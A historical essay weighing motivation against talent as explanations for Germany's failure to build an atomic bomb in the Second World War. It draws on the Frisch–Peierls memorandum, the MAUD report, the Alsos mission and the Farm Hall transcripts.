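# Motivation and talent as explanations for Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War

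## What did the German and Allied projects do, and what needs explaining?

The German uranium project researched nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, from 1939 to 1945. A loose group of institutes that called itself the Uranium Club did the work, at first under Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons office. The army had a nuclear physics section by June 1939, three years before the American army took charge of building a bomb. Yet when Germany surrendered in May 1945, its scientists had neither a working nuclear reactor nor a bomb design. The Manhattan Project, the American-led industrial programme in which Britain and Canada took part, tested a bomb that July, and the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs in August.

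Physicists and historians have argued ever since about why Germany, where chemists discovered fission, fell so far behind. One explanation is that German scientists were less motivated because, unlike the Allied scientists, they did not believe that the war might depend on their success. The main rival explanation is that Germany lacked talent. The Nazi government had driven out many of the country's best physicists, and those who stayed made basic mistakes. Much of the dispute is about who understood which parts of the physics and when, so the physics needs explaining first.

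### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which are isotopes, or forms of the same element that differ in weight. When a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split in two. The fragments weigh slightly less than the original, and the lost mass becomes energy, millions of times as much as any chemical reaction yields. The split also releases two or three neutrons. If on average at least one of them splits another nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself.

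Natural uranium alone cannot sustain a chain reaction because of uranium-238. Fission neutrons emerge at about 20 million metres per second, and uranium-238 tends to slow them and absorb them without splitting. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, a survey of the wartime reactor experiments, explains that slowing the neutrons enough solves this problem. At a couple of thousand metres per second, a neutron is more than 200 times as likely to split a given uranium-235 nucleus as to be absorbed by a given uranium-238 nucleus. Uranium-238 nuclei outnumber uranium-235 nuclei by only about 140 to one, so fission is more likely than absorption. Physicists therefore spread lumps of uranium through a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many, but graphite and heavy water (water that contains a rare, heavier form of hydrogen) both work. Wartime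 physicists called this arrangement a pile; it is now called a reactor.

A pile cannot explode like a bomb because it relies on slow neutrons, which make the chain reaction too slow. A kilogram of uranium-235 holds about 2.5 × 10²⁴ nuclei. If each fission causes two more, it takes about 80 doublings to split them all, since 2⁸⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²⁴. With fast neutrons each doubling lasts roughly a hundredth of a microsecond, so all 80 take less than a microsecond. With slow neutrons each doubling takes thousands of times longer. Gosling (2010) writes in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history, that the metal might then blow itself apart before the reaction had gone very far, and do little damage. A bomb therefore needs fast neutrons, and it needs nearly pure uranium-235 because uranium-238 would take too many of those neutrons out of the reaction.

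A bomb also needs enough fissile material. Neutrons arise throughout a lump of metal but escape through its surface. A larger sphere has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the smallest amount in which the chain reaction sustains itself. For a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 it is 46 kilograms, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). Wartime estimates varied widely, partly because the critical mass depends strongly on quantities that were hard to measure. In one calculation in *Novel Time-Independent Model for Determining the Critical Mass of a Fissile Nuclide*, raising the assumed likelihood of fission by 7 per cent cuts the critical mass from 56 kilograms to 46. A heavy shell that reflects neutrons inward reduces the critical mass, and compressing the metal to twice its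 normal density cuts it to a quarter.

There were two routes to the fissile material for a bomb. One was enrichment, the separation of uranium-235 from uranium-238. Isotopes of an element behave alike in chemical reactions, so these two have to be separated by their difference in weight. That difference is little more than one per cent, so each pass separates them only slightly.

The other route was to make plutonium in a reactor, then called a pile. A uranium-238 nucleus that captures a neutron turns, after two radioactive decays, into plutonium, element 94, which splits at least as readily as uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate it from the spent fuel. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, estimate that a 100-megawatt pile would need about 80 days to make six kilograms, roughly the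 amount in the Nagasaki bomb. The drawbacks were intensely radioactive waste and a contaminating isotope, plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously and can set the bomb off too early. To prevent this, the Americans had to crush the plutonium inward with precisely timed explosives.

### Two projects in parallel

In December 1938 the Berlin radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element about half as heavy. Lise Meitner, a former colleague who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split. Hahn and Strassmann published their result in January, and within months physicists in Paris had reported that fission releases the extra neutrons that make a chain reaction possible. This research was still being published openly, so physicists in Germany and abroad could read it.

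In April 1939, two letters alerted the German authorities to the potential of nuclear fission. One, from Göttingen, led Abraham Esau, the physics head of the Reich Research Council, to call a meeting in Berlin late that month, and Germany soon banned exports of uranium compounds. (Reed dates the meeting to 29 April; *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) dates it to the 24th.) The other came from Paul Harteck, a Hamburg physical chemist, who told the army that fission might yield a very powerful explosive.

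When war came, the army pushed Esau aside. Its nuclear physicist, Kurt Diebner, summoned leading scientists to Berlin on 16 and 26 September. At the second meeting Werner Heisenberg, perhaps the most eminent theoretical physicist left in the country, was assigned to work out the theory. By December Heisenberg had reported that natural uranium could yield energy if combined with heavy water or very pure carbon, and that almost pure uranium-235 would make an explosive several powers of ten more powerful than any existing one. In January 1940 the army took over half of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin.

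The Americans started more slowly. On 11 October 1939 President Roosevelt heard the contents of a letter in which Albert Einstein warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. Roosevelt set up a committee, which first spent money in February 1940, when it spent $6,000. The physics of the bomb came from Britain, where Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Birmingham, wrote a short memorandum in March 1940 on how fast neutrons would set off a mass of nearly pure uranium-235. They badly underestimated the critical mass, but the principle was right. A British committee code-named MAUD followed up the memorandum and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in about two years. Two months earlier, an American review panel had still discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons.

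After the MAUD report the Americans moved quickly, though Gosling stresses that no single decision created the American project. On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. By 19 January 1942, with the United States now at war, Bush had the president's approval to continue. The army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August and in September put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in command. On 2 December Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, and on 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. Meanwhile, German Army Ordnance was giving up control of the uranium project, which continued as laboratory research.

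Until 1942 the two efforts were closer than the outcome suggests. By Reed's count, the American government's research contracts on fission and isotope separation between the autumn of 1940 and Pearl Harbor came to about $300,000, a sum the German project could match. Popp and colleagues note that Heisenberg's group in Leipzig and Fermi's in Chicago both saw neutrons multiply in a pile around the middle of 1942, although Fermi was working with far more material. The projects diverged after that, as the Americans built enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium piles at Hanford in Washington State. They set off a plutonium bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, then dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. The German groups spent the last two years of the war moving their experiments away from air raids.

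### What the Alsos mission found

The Allies did not know how little progress the Germans had made. In 1943 Groves launched an intelligence mission, code-named Alsos, which followed the Allied armies through Italy and then, with the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit as its scientific head, into France and Germany. Its breakthrough came in November 1944, when it seized letters and files from the Strasbourg office of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest collaborators. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit's later description of them as "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research.

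The papers came from one man's office and might have been misleading, but finds the following spring supported them. On 23 April 1945 American troops took the village of Haigerloch in southern Germany, where the last German pile stood in a former wine cellar. Hundreds of uranium cubes, its fuel, were buried in a nearby field, and the heavy water was hidden in petrol cans in a mill. The mission also collected some 400 secret reports. It did not find even a preliminary stage of bomb development in the reports or the laboratories. The British then held ten of the German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England fitted with hidden microphones, from 3 July 1945 to 3 January 1946, by the Nuclear Museum's dates. Their recorded conversations and the reports are the main evidence for what these men knew.

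One claim conflicts with the Alsos verdict. In PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, Mark Walker, the American historian who wrote the first study based on the full set of reports, says that a small group under Diebner tested a device in the last months of the war. It used a hollow shell of chemical explosive, apparently meant to provoke both fission and fusion. It is unclear whether the device produced any nuclear reaction, and Walker thinks it would at best have been far weaker than the bombs dropped on Japan. Popp and colleagues dismiss bombs that rely on this kind of fusion as impossible. Even on Walker's reading, the group improvised the device without any production of uranium-235 or plutonium to support it.

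### The size of the two efforts

Popp and de Klerk put the German workforce at under 100 people, spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities, and the cost from 1939 to 1945 at about 10 million marks. The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, many of them construction workers, and the project cost about 2 billion dollars.

The ratio of American to German spending depends on the exchange rate. Popp and de Klerk equate 10 million marks with 2 million dollars, or 5 marks to the dollar, which gives their ratio of 1,000 to 1. Three years later, in their paper with Reed, they gave the 1940 rate as 2.5 marks to the dollar. At that rate the German budget was 4 million dollars and the ratio was 500 to 1, which is the better figure because it rests on a stated rate. A third comparison allows for the size of the two economies. Popp and colleagues infer that 2 billion marks was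 about as heavy a burden on Germany as 2 billion dollars was on the United States, which makes the American effort about 200 times the German one.

All of these ratios compare a research project with a construction project. Oak Ridge cost about 1.2 billion dollars and Hanford 390 million. The nearest American counterpart to the Uranium Club would be a laboratory. Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed and assembled, had cost about 74 million dollars by the end of 1945, still more than 18 times the German total at 2.5 marks to the dollar.

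### Three gaps with possibly different causes

Historians need to explain why Germany was so far behind the Allies, rather than why it had no bomb by May 1945, since the Manhattan Project did not have one by then either. Accounts of the failure often do not distinguish between three things Germany lacked: an industrial programme, an understanding of how a bomb works, and a self-sustaining pile.

Germany never began an industrial programme to build a bomb. It built no enrichment plant and no reactor for making plutonium, and Popp and de Klerk could not find a single graduate engineer in the uranium project. Popp and colleagues conclude that a German bomb programme "did not fail as is often assumed; rather, it was never started". Yet the government spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket. Any explanation has to account for why the people with the power to order a bomb programme did not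 do so, and for what the scientists had told them.

The evidence on how well the Germans understood the bomb is more mixed. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never produced an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Army Ordnance's own review of the project, from February 1942, covers the fission of uranium-235 by slow neutrons and of uranium-238 by fast ones, but leaves out the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, the process that drives a bomb. Heisenberg did know in 1939 that the explosive had to be almost pure uranium-235 (though for a mistaken reason), and von Weizsäcker saw in 1940 that a pile might breed a new explosive. But Heisenberg never calculated a precise critical mass, as Gottstein (2016) acknowledges in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*. The lack of an exact figure matters less than it may seem, because an American panel in November 1941 could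 say only that the critical mass lay between 2 and 100 kilograms. That panel, however, was checking the MAUD committee's worked-out theory, while Popp and de Klerk found that the German review's short chapter on explosives cited no secret reports. The Germans knew what materials could make a bomb, but nobody seems to have worked through the physics.

The Germans ran 22 pile experiments between 1940 and 1945, and none reached a self-sustaining reaction. This was the project's one openly stated goal, so it is the fairest test of the scientists' competence, although shortages of heavy water and uranium metal make the failure harder to interpret.

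The Allied record shows that these gaps need not go together. Fermi began working towards a pile in 1939 while seeing "little likelihood of an atomic bomb", so a pile did not require a theory of the weapon or even much belief in it. The industrial programme did not have to wait for a pile either. On 1 December 1942, the day before Fermi's pile ran, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. Germany's lack of a pile therefore cannot by itself explain its lack of an industrial programme.

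The missing bomb theory is harder to classify as a cause or an effect. Popp and colleagues treat it as a cause, because officials had no basis for committing large resources without a sound estimate of what a bomb would require. But they also say that Heisenberg's task was to devise a source of power, not a bomb. If so, the theory was missing partly because of what the authorities had asked for. The reports alone do not show whether the physicists were unable to do the calculation or had no reason to try.

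## What exactly do the motivation and talent explanations claim?

On the evening of 6 August 1945, after news of the Hiroshima bomb reached Farm Hall, Hahn asked Heisenberg whether a bomb would really need as much as 30 kilograms of uranium-235. Heisenberg thought so, but admitted that he had "never worked it out as I never believed one could get pure 235". The physicist Jeremy Bernstein published the exchange with a commentary in The New York Review of Books in 1992. On the motivation explanation, Heisenberg saw no reason to do the calculation, while on the talent explanation, he failed to do a basic calculation that Frisch and Peierls had done five years earlier.

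### Motivation

Shifman (2020), a physicist at the University of Minnesota, gives the most direct statement of the motivation explanation. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* blames "a huge difference in motivations". Shifman writes that the few who worked under Heisenberg were "not enthusiastic enough (and, perhaps, less talented)", and did not feel that the survival of civilisation depended on their success. The argument takes up a few sentences at the end of lecture notes for first-year students. It follows a long quotation from Peierls about errors of judgement, but the point about motivation is Shifman's own.

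Spelled out as an argument, the explanation needs four premises:

1. Building a bomb during the war took an extraordinary effort from both scientists and governments.
2. People make such an effort only if they think that the stakes are very high and that their work can make a difference in time.
3. Allied scientists and leaders thought so, and their German counterparts did not.
4. Germany could have got much further if it had tried as hard.

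Supporters tend to leave the fourth premise unstated, but the argument fails without it. If Germany lacked the physicists or the industry, more urgency would have changed little. Shifman's aside about talent casts some doubt on that premise.

"Motivation" can also mean at least three things. The first is how hard individual scientists worked. Peierls, who had been Heisenberg's student in the late 1920s, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1993 that the Germans pursued a chain reaction "with a very small team, and without great urgency". The American Institute of Physics' online exhibit *Fission Research* includes the view that Heisenberg used the project to prove his worth to the authorities and turned to particle physics once he had senior posts in Berlin. Such claims may hold for some scientists and not others. Bernstein, for example, calls Harteck the most competent and dedicated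 scientist in the project.

Motivation may instead mean that the scientists believed the outcome of the war depended on them. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, wrote in a memoir that Allied scientists were "eager" to build the bomb because they trusted Churchill and Roosevelt and wanted to stop the other side from getting one. This motivation combines the beliefs that victory matters and that a bomb can arrive in time to affect it. A scientist could want a German victory and still think the bomb irrelevant. Walker's *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990) takes a similar view. It argues that until 1942 the Germans expected the war to end soon and had no interest in weapons for the distant future, and that afterwards they could see no bomb would be ready before it ended.

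Or it may mean that the state committed itself because somebody convinced its leaders of the stakes. At Farm Hall, Harteck thought the Germans might have succeeded if the highest authorities had been "prepared to sacrifice everything". Heisenberg said the scientists would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to recommend that the government put 120,000 men to work. If this was the difference that mattered, the physicists on the two sides could have worked equally hard.

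Von Weizsäcker's remark that the physicists had not wanted to succeed "on principle" is a separate claim, because it describes deliberate restraint and not just a lack of urgency.

Gottstein's explanation could be a problem for all three versions. Gottstein rejects moral scruples, sabotage and incompetence as explanations, and argues that the project wound down because a bomb seemed to cost too much and take too long to help win the war. If that is right, the lack of urgency followed from a judgement about feasibility, and anyone who thinks motivation was decisive has to show that more determined people would have judged differently.

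### Talent

The talent explanation also requires that better physics could have changed the outcome. If Germany would have failed even with better physics, neither its physicists' mistakes nor the departure of better physicists explains the failure.

One version of the talent explanation is that Germany expelled too many of its physicists. A 1948 piece in Physics Today argued that a "sufficient residue" of skilled people had remained, citing Heisenberg's Nobel Prize, synthetic rubber and the V-weapons. The rubber and the weapons show that Germany still had capable chemists and engineers, but they are weak evidence about its nuclear physicists.

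The other version of the talent explanation concerns Heisenberg and those who stayed. Peierls described Heisenberg as a brilliant theoretician who was "always very casual about numbers". When Peierls was his student, Heisenberg's first assignment to him was to check whether the uncertainty principle could explain a recent observation in spectroscopy. A rough estimate would have shown that the effect was at least 100 times too large. This was years before the Nazis took power, so the expulsions cannot explain the weakness, though they may explain why nobody corrected it later, if the colleagues most likely to object had gone.

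Bernstein is among the firmest supporters of this second version, yet he concedes much of its premise about the outcome. In 1991 he replied to letters from the historian Paul Lawrence Rose and others about Weisskopf's memoir. He called Weisskopf's statement false and attributed Heisenberg's missing estimate of the critical mass to "incompetence". But he added that a correct figure would probably not have affected the project, because the Germans first expected a quick victory and later thought a bomb would come too late. This explains the outcome by German beliefs about the war, which is close to the motivation explanation. In his 1992 commentary he gives the calculation more weight, treating it as a point where the two projects diverged, because the Allies could act on Frisch and Peierls's figure. The talent explanation needs something like this later position. Even then, Bernstein notes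 that Army Ordnance was using a figure of about 100 kilograms, so the army was not relying on Heisenberg's guesses of a ton or more.

### Peierls and Goudsmit

Peierls is hard to assign to either camp. In a 1971 exchange in The New York Review of Books, a reader, Jeffrey Frey, attributed the failure to a mistake about graphite, inept administration and a lack of experimental ingenuity, and expressly left out "force of will". Peierls replied that his impression was "very similar", though he had not studied the material as a historian would.

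His 1993 account is different. In it, the Germans never overcame their pessimism about separating isotopes on a large scale, so the size of a bomb seemed an academic question and nobody made a serious effort to calculate it. Since they regarded a bomb as irrelevant to the war, they did not ask the government for a crash programme. Their mistaken belief about feasibility thus removed the motive to do the calculation that could have corrected it. Most Allied physicists started from the same pessimism, and Peierls thought that most of those who might have considered the question would have guessed that a bomb needed tons of uranium-235.

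The playwright Michael Frayn, whose *Copenhagen* dramatises Heisenberg's wartime visit to Niels Bohr, also combined the two explanations. In a postscript that Partisan Review (2003) quotes, he concludes that Heisenberg never did the necessary calculation, but also writes that the effects of "real enthusiasm and real determination are incalculable".

Goudsmit gave the first full answer in *Alsos* (1947), his book about the mission. His argument was broader than Peierls's summary of it as a charge of "gross incompetence". According to Walker, Goudsmit claimed that science under fascism could probably never equal science in a democracy, because a totalitarian climate bred complacency, politics in science and hero worship.

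Complacency belongs with motivation, because people who believe they are ahead have little reason to hurry, even if they badly want to win. According to Time, Goudsmit told a Senate hearing that leading German physicists had thought atomic weapons were "a hundred years away" and that the Allies were even further from them than Germany. Hero worship and politics are closer to talent, though they concern how a country uses its scientists more than how many it has. Bernstein gives the example of Heisenberg's pile design, which used flat uranium plates. It dominated the project for most of the war because of his prestige, although a rival group had a better design using cubes.

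Goudsmit's *Alsos* is a poor guide to what the Germans knew. He wrote that they imagined a bomb as a reactor out of control and had not seriously considered plutonium, and both claims were wrong. Walker traces the first claim to a second-hand report in November 1944 that Hahn's institute put the minimum size of a bomb at eight tons, which was probably the mass of a reactor. Goudsmit also wanted to keep American research free of tight military control and used Germany as a warning. His parents had died at Auschwitz, and Walker thinks he could no longer be completely objective about German science.

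Goudsmit's factual errors do not refute his claim about complacency, which the Farm Hall transcripts partly support. But Mott (1948), reviewing *Alsos* in *Nature*, pointed out that Goudsmit did not say whether fear of a German bomb had strongly motivated Allied strategy. This is a gap, because comparing the two sides' motivation requires evidence about both.

### Does desperate need produce discoveries?

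The motivation explanation reflects a more general idea, that scientists achieve far more when they desperately need an answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky put a version of it into a short story, "The Failures of Eld Science". A teacher in an imagined future asks why Einstein, Schrödinger and others failed for over 30 years to see their error about quantum physics. A student named Brennan blames a "lack of pragmatic motivation" and contrasts them with the Manhattan Project, which had a definite goal in wartime. The teacher says this is only close to the answer, and that the real fault was that the old scientists found it acceptable to take 30 years over a problem.

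The essayist Gwern Branwen quotes the story in *On Really Trying* and goes further, suggesting that the great physicists of the past would find the new theory if they had the necessary data and faced execution in a few months. Branwen writes, "It's all about motivation."

Neither text is a study of the German case. Yudkowsky's is fiction, and Branwen's is mostly a collection of anecdotes about people who solved hard problems. Nobody has counted the people who were just as desperate and failed. By 1944 Germany was in desperate need, and its physicists, as Bernstein describes them, were frantically trying to build a reactor. This is a difficulty for the idea that desperation helps people solve hard problems, because need does not help once time and materials have run out.

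Branwen mentions the German project only in passing, to make a different point. Heisenberg reached a reasonable figure for the critical mass within about a week of hearing about Hiroshima. He was a prisoner and the war in Europe was over, so he had no desperate need for the answer, but he now knew that a bomb was possible. The teacher's diagnosis fits the Germans better than the student's. Hahn said at Farm Hall that he had not expected a bomb for another twenty years.

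### What each explanation predicts

A small budget and an unfinished theory of the bomb are consistent with every version of both explanations, so we can't use them to tell the two explanations apart. The following evidence could be used to do so.

| Claim | What the record should show if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| German scientists worked less hard | A slow pace, side projects and feasible experiments that nobody tried | Sustained work on the pile that still failed |
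| They did not think the war depended on them | Reports that treat the bomb as a long-term matter, and little worry about an Allied one | Urgent warnings about what would happen if the Allies got there first |
| Nobody convinced the state | Modest requests, and officials who never heard a firm estimate | A clear proposal that officials understood and refused |
| Germany had lost the ability it needed | Exiles doing work for the Allies that nobody left in Germany could do | German physicists solving the same problems, or the Allies succeeding mainly without exiles |
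| Those who stayed were not good enough | Mistakes that survived serious work and criticism | Correct answers as soon as somebody had a reason to look for them |

Timing also helps test the two explanations. Most of the expulsions came before the war, so if they were decisive, the Allies should have led from the start, at least in theoretical work. If urgency was decisive, the gap should have opened when Allied urgency rose in 1941 and 1942. Each prediction is partly right, since Britain was ahead on theory by 1940 but German and Allied pile experiments stayed at a similar stage until 1942.

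### The émigrés brought both

The two explanations are hard to separate mainly because motivation and talent arrived in Britain and America together, often in the same people. Shifman writes that Hitler had driven out the European scientists at Los Alamos, and that they worked out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bernstein names Fermi, Eugene Wigner, Hans Bethe, Peierls, Bohr and Edward Teller among the refugees who made the "American" bomb, and remarks that this never seemed to occur to the Germans at Farm Hall. Peierls corrected a French calculation of the critical mass early in 1940, and by Shifman's account he hesitated to publish the result in case it helped the Germans. Nobody can say how much his skill and his fear each contributed to what followed.

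Nazi policy weakened German physics, strengthened Allied physics and gave the Allies recruits with strong personal reasons to hurry. It may also have affected motivation within Germany, since the physicists who remained had not been expelled and had chosen to stay.

The Allies' fear also depended on their opinion of German talent. Thomas Powers, an American writer on the German project, says that Weisskopf and many other émigrés feared from the start of the war that Heisenberg would build a bomb. They knew how good a physicist he was, and they would have had less reason to hurry if they had thought less of him.

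Ability could create urgency in a second way. Frisch and Peierls's calculation made the bomb look practicable, and so made a German bomb look like a real danger. Their figure of about 600 grams was an underestimate, which made the task look easier and the danger nearer than they were, so a mistake by two very able physicists increased the Allies' motivation.

Motivation and talent are so closely linked that comparing Germany with the United States cannot separate their effects. More useful evidence comes from cases where one varied without the other, such as American-born physicists before and after they began to take the danger seriously, or countries that had able physicists but no exiles.

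## How urgent was the Allied effort, and what did urgency change?

Allied urgency changed a great deal during the war, while many of the same scientists worked on the bomb throughout, which makes it possible to see the effect of urgency separately from that of talent. Officials in Washington were in no hurry until late 1941. From 1942 they were in a great hurry, largely because they feared a German bomb, and by late 1944 they had good evidence that there was no German bomb to race against.

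### Two warnings about Germany

The first warnings came from refugees. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, helped Einstein to draft the *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, dated 2 August 1939 (Einstein, 1939). Einstein wrote that physicists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium soon. He called a bomb "conceivable – though much less certain", and thought a boat could carry one into a port but that it might be too heavy for an aircraft. His evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines, and von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating some of the American experiments.

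Einstein's letter asked only for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, attention to the supply of uranium ore, and extra money for university laboratories, some of it from private donors. Alexander Sachs, the economist who took the letter to Roosevelt, waited more than two months for a meeting. Gosling writes that Szilard and his friends saw the delay as a sign that the president did not take the danger seriously. Roosevelt was noncommittal when they met, but came round over breakfast the next morning.

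Frisch and Peierls had a more definite reason to be afraid, because they had calculated how small a bomb might be. In Shifman's telling, Peierls went to Frisch's office in February 1940 to ask whether he should publish a paper on the critical mass of uranium. Frisch saw no harm in it, because Bohr had shown that a bomb was impossible. A few days later Frisch came back and asked what would happen if they considered only uranium-235. (*Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* dates Peierls's formula to a paper of 1939, which fits poorly with Shifman's unsent manuscript.)

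The mean free path is the average distance a fast neutron travels in uranium-235 before it hits a nucleus. It equals 1/(nσ), where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ is the cross-section, the effective target area of one nucleus. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls took the metal's density as 15 grams per cubic centimetre, which gives an n of about 3.8 × 10²². They assumed a σ of 10⁻²³ square centimetres, so the mean free path came to 2.6 centimetres. For 2.3 neutrons per fission, and with no neutrons bouncing off nuclei, they calculated a critical radius of 0.8 times the mean free path, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.

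The weak point in Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical radius was the fission cross-section, σ, which nobody had measured for fast neutrons in uranium-235. If σ is half as large, the radius doubles and the mass goes up eightfold. According to *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026), the value in their memorandum was twenty times the known one, and they also ignored scattering, which was known to be large. But they were right that fast neutrons would drive the explosion, and they estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite.

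Frisch and Peierls also proposed a way to separate the uranium-235, using a method recently developed by the German chemist Klaus Clusius that separated isotopes in a tube with one hot wall and one cold one. They estimated that about 100,000 such tubes would yield 100 grams of 90 per cent pure uranium-235 a day. At that rate, a plant would make what they thought was a critical mass in under a week. The bomb therefore seemed to require a large factory rather than the resources of a whole national economy.

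Frisch and Peierls had no information that anybody in Germany was working on such a weapon, and thought it quite possible that nobody there had yet seen the connection between isotope separation and a bomb. But they worried because the relevant theory was already in print and no shelter would protect people from the weapon. They thought the best reply to a German bomb would be a "counter-threat with a similar bomb". Separating the uranium would take several months even if everything went well, so a country that waited until it knew Germany had a bomb would start too late. They therefore wanted production to begin as soon as possible, even if Britain never meant to attack with the weapon. They doubted that it was suitable for Britain to use, since it would probably kill large numbers of civilians.

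Popp and colleagues think Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum in a few days, and it was ready by mid-March 1940. Fear of Germany probably explains why they wrote to the government instead of publishing, but it does not explain their result, which came from asking a question that other able physicists, including Bohr, had not pursued.

### Why fear alone produced so little

Fear of a German bomb was not enough to make the American project take off in 1939. Roosevelt's uranium committee, under Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards, lacked a "sense of urgency", according to the Nuclear Museum's *Early Government Support* (2014). Its first small grant went towards graphite and uranium oxide for the pile that Fermi and Szilard were building at Columbia University. Private foundations paid for most of the work on fission in 1939 and 1940.

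In June 1940 Bush persuaded Roosevelt, in under ten minutes, to set up a committee of scientists to organise research for the war. It took over the uranium work, but its early priorities included radar, anti-submarine warfare and a new kind of fuse. Bush barred foreign-born scientists from membership for security reasons, so the people who feared Germany most had no say in how fast the committee moved.

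Some Americans shared their worry by early 1941. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, campaigned for faster work. Karl Compton, a physicist then working on radar, passed Lawrence's views to Bush and warned that Germany was undoubtedly making progress. He added that the British were ahead, though he considered them inferior to the Americans in numbers and ability.

Bush responded by asking the National Academy of Sciences for a review. A panel under Karl's brother Arthur Compton, a physicist at Chicago, said on 17 May that the country might have radioactive material to drop on an enemy by 1943, a pile to drive ships in three or four years, and a bomb after that, certainly not before 1945. A second panel, which looked at the engineering, reported on 11 July that it could promise no immediate applications. Bush wanted to know whether uranium would matter in a war the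 United States might soon enter, and neither panel could tell him that it would.

A draft of the MAUD report reached him a few days later. George Thomson, a British physicist, had chaired the committee since 1940, and James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, had started using the Liverpool cyclotron with Frisch to measure the cross-sections that the memorandum had guessed at. The committee's estimate of the critical mass was far higher than 600 grams. Gosling gives ten kilograms, and *The atomic bomb* (2026) gives about 11. Existing aircraft could still carry a bomb of that size. The committee recommended making the material by one method, gaseous diffusion, on a massive scale, and thought that the bomb could be ready in time to affect the war.

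When the MAUD report reached American officials in 1941, they had known about the possible German threat for almost two years. The report explained how a bomb could work, how it could be made and when it could be ready, and Gosling calls it the point at which the American effort turned the corner. It also made the German threat more believable, because if the British could work out how to build a bomb, so could the country that had discovered fission. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 without waiting for a new American panel to check them.

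MAUD alone does not explain why the American effort sped up. In October Roosevelt told Bush to move as quickly as possible, but not beyond research and development. The American panel reported on 6 November that separating enough uranium-235 would cost between $50 million and $100 million, and Bush sent its findings to the president three weeks later. Roosevelt did not reply until January 1942, after Pearl Harbor. The evidence therefore fits a combination of fear, a credible estimate and entry into the war better than any one of them alone. The same physicists worked slowly in 1940 and fast in 1942, so a lack of talent had not held them back.

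### Buying time with money

Bush told Roosevelt on 9 March 1942 that he had "expedited this work in every way possible" (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*). He thought a bomb might be ready in 1944 if the work was hurried. Roosevelt replied two days later that he wanted the work pushed and that time was "very much of the essence".

The main problem was that nobody knew the best way to make the bomb material. There were four serious methods, and the leaders had set aside a fifth. Most of what follows comes from Gosling's history.

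| Method | How it works | State when the Americans were choosing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | A magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones bend more | A single instrument of the 1940 type would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram | The first four production units ran together in April 1944, four months late |
| Gaseous diffusion | Uranium gas passes through a barrier full of tiny holes, and lighter molecules get through slightly more often | Nobody could make a barrier that worked | The plant took in its first gas in January 1945 |
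| Centrifuge | A spinning cylinder pushes the heavier gas outwards | It needed tens of thousands of machines, and parts of the model kept failing | Groves and his colleagues dropped it in November 1942 |
| Pile | Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists then extract | No pile had sustained a chain reaction | The first Hanford pile started in September 1944 |
| Thermal diffusion | The lighter isotope collects near a hot wall and rises | Bush and his deputy thought it would take too long | Groves revived it in 1944 to give uranium a slight first enrichment |

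On 23 May 1942 the scientific leaders recommended that the government push four methods of producing fissile material towards full production at once, because they could not tell which would work best and, with the war possibly at stake, did not want to abandon any. The proposed budget for 1943 gave the army $54 million for development, materials, engineering and sites, and left the scientists about $30 million for university research and pilot plants.

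When Groves arrived in September, he judged nearly everything by speed. On 5 October he gave the Chicago laboratory a week to settle on a pile design. He said that a wrong decision was better than none, and that the laboratory should pursue several designs if none stood out, because time was worth more than money. That autumn he asked DuPont to assess the plutonium scheme. Its engineers answered that mass production by 1945 was possible under the best conditions but unlikely. Groves went ahead anyway. In November he and his colleagues took gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the pile straight to full scale, without the usual small trial plants.

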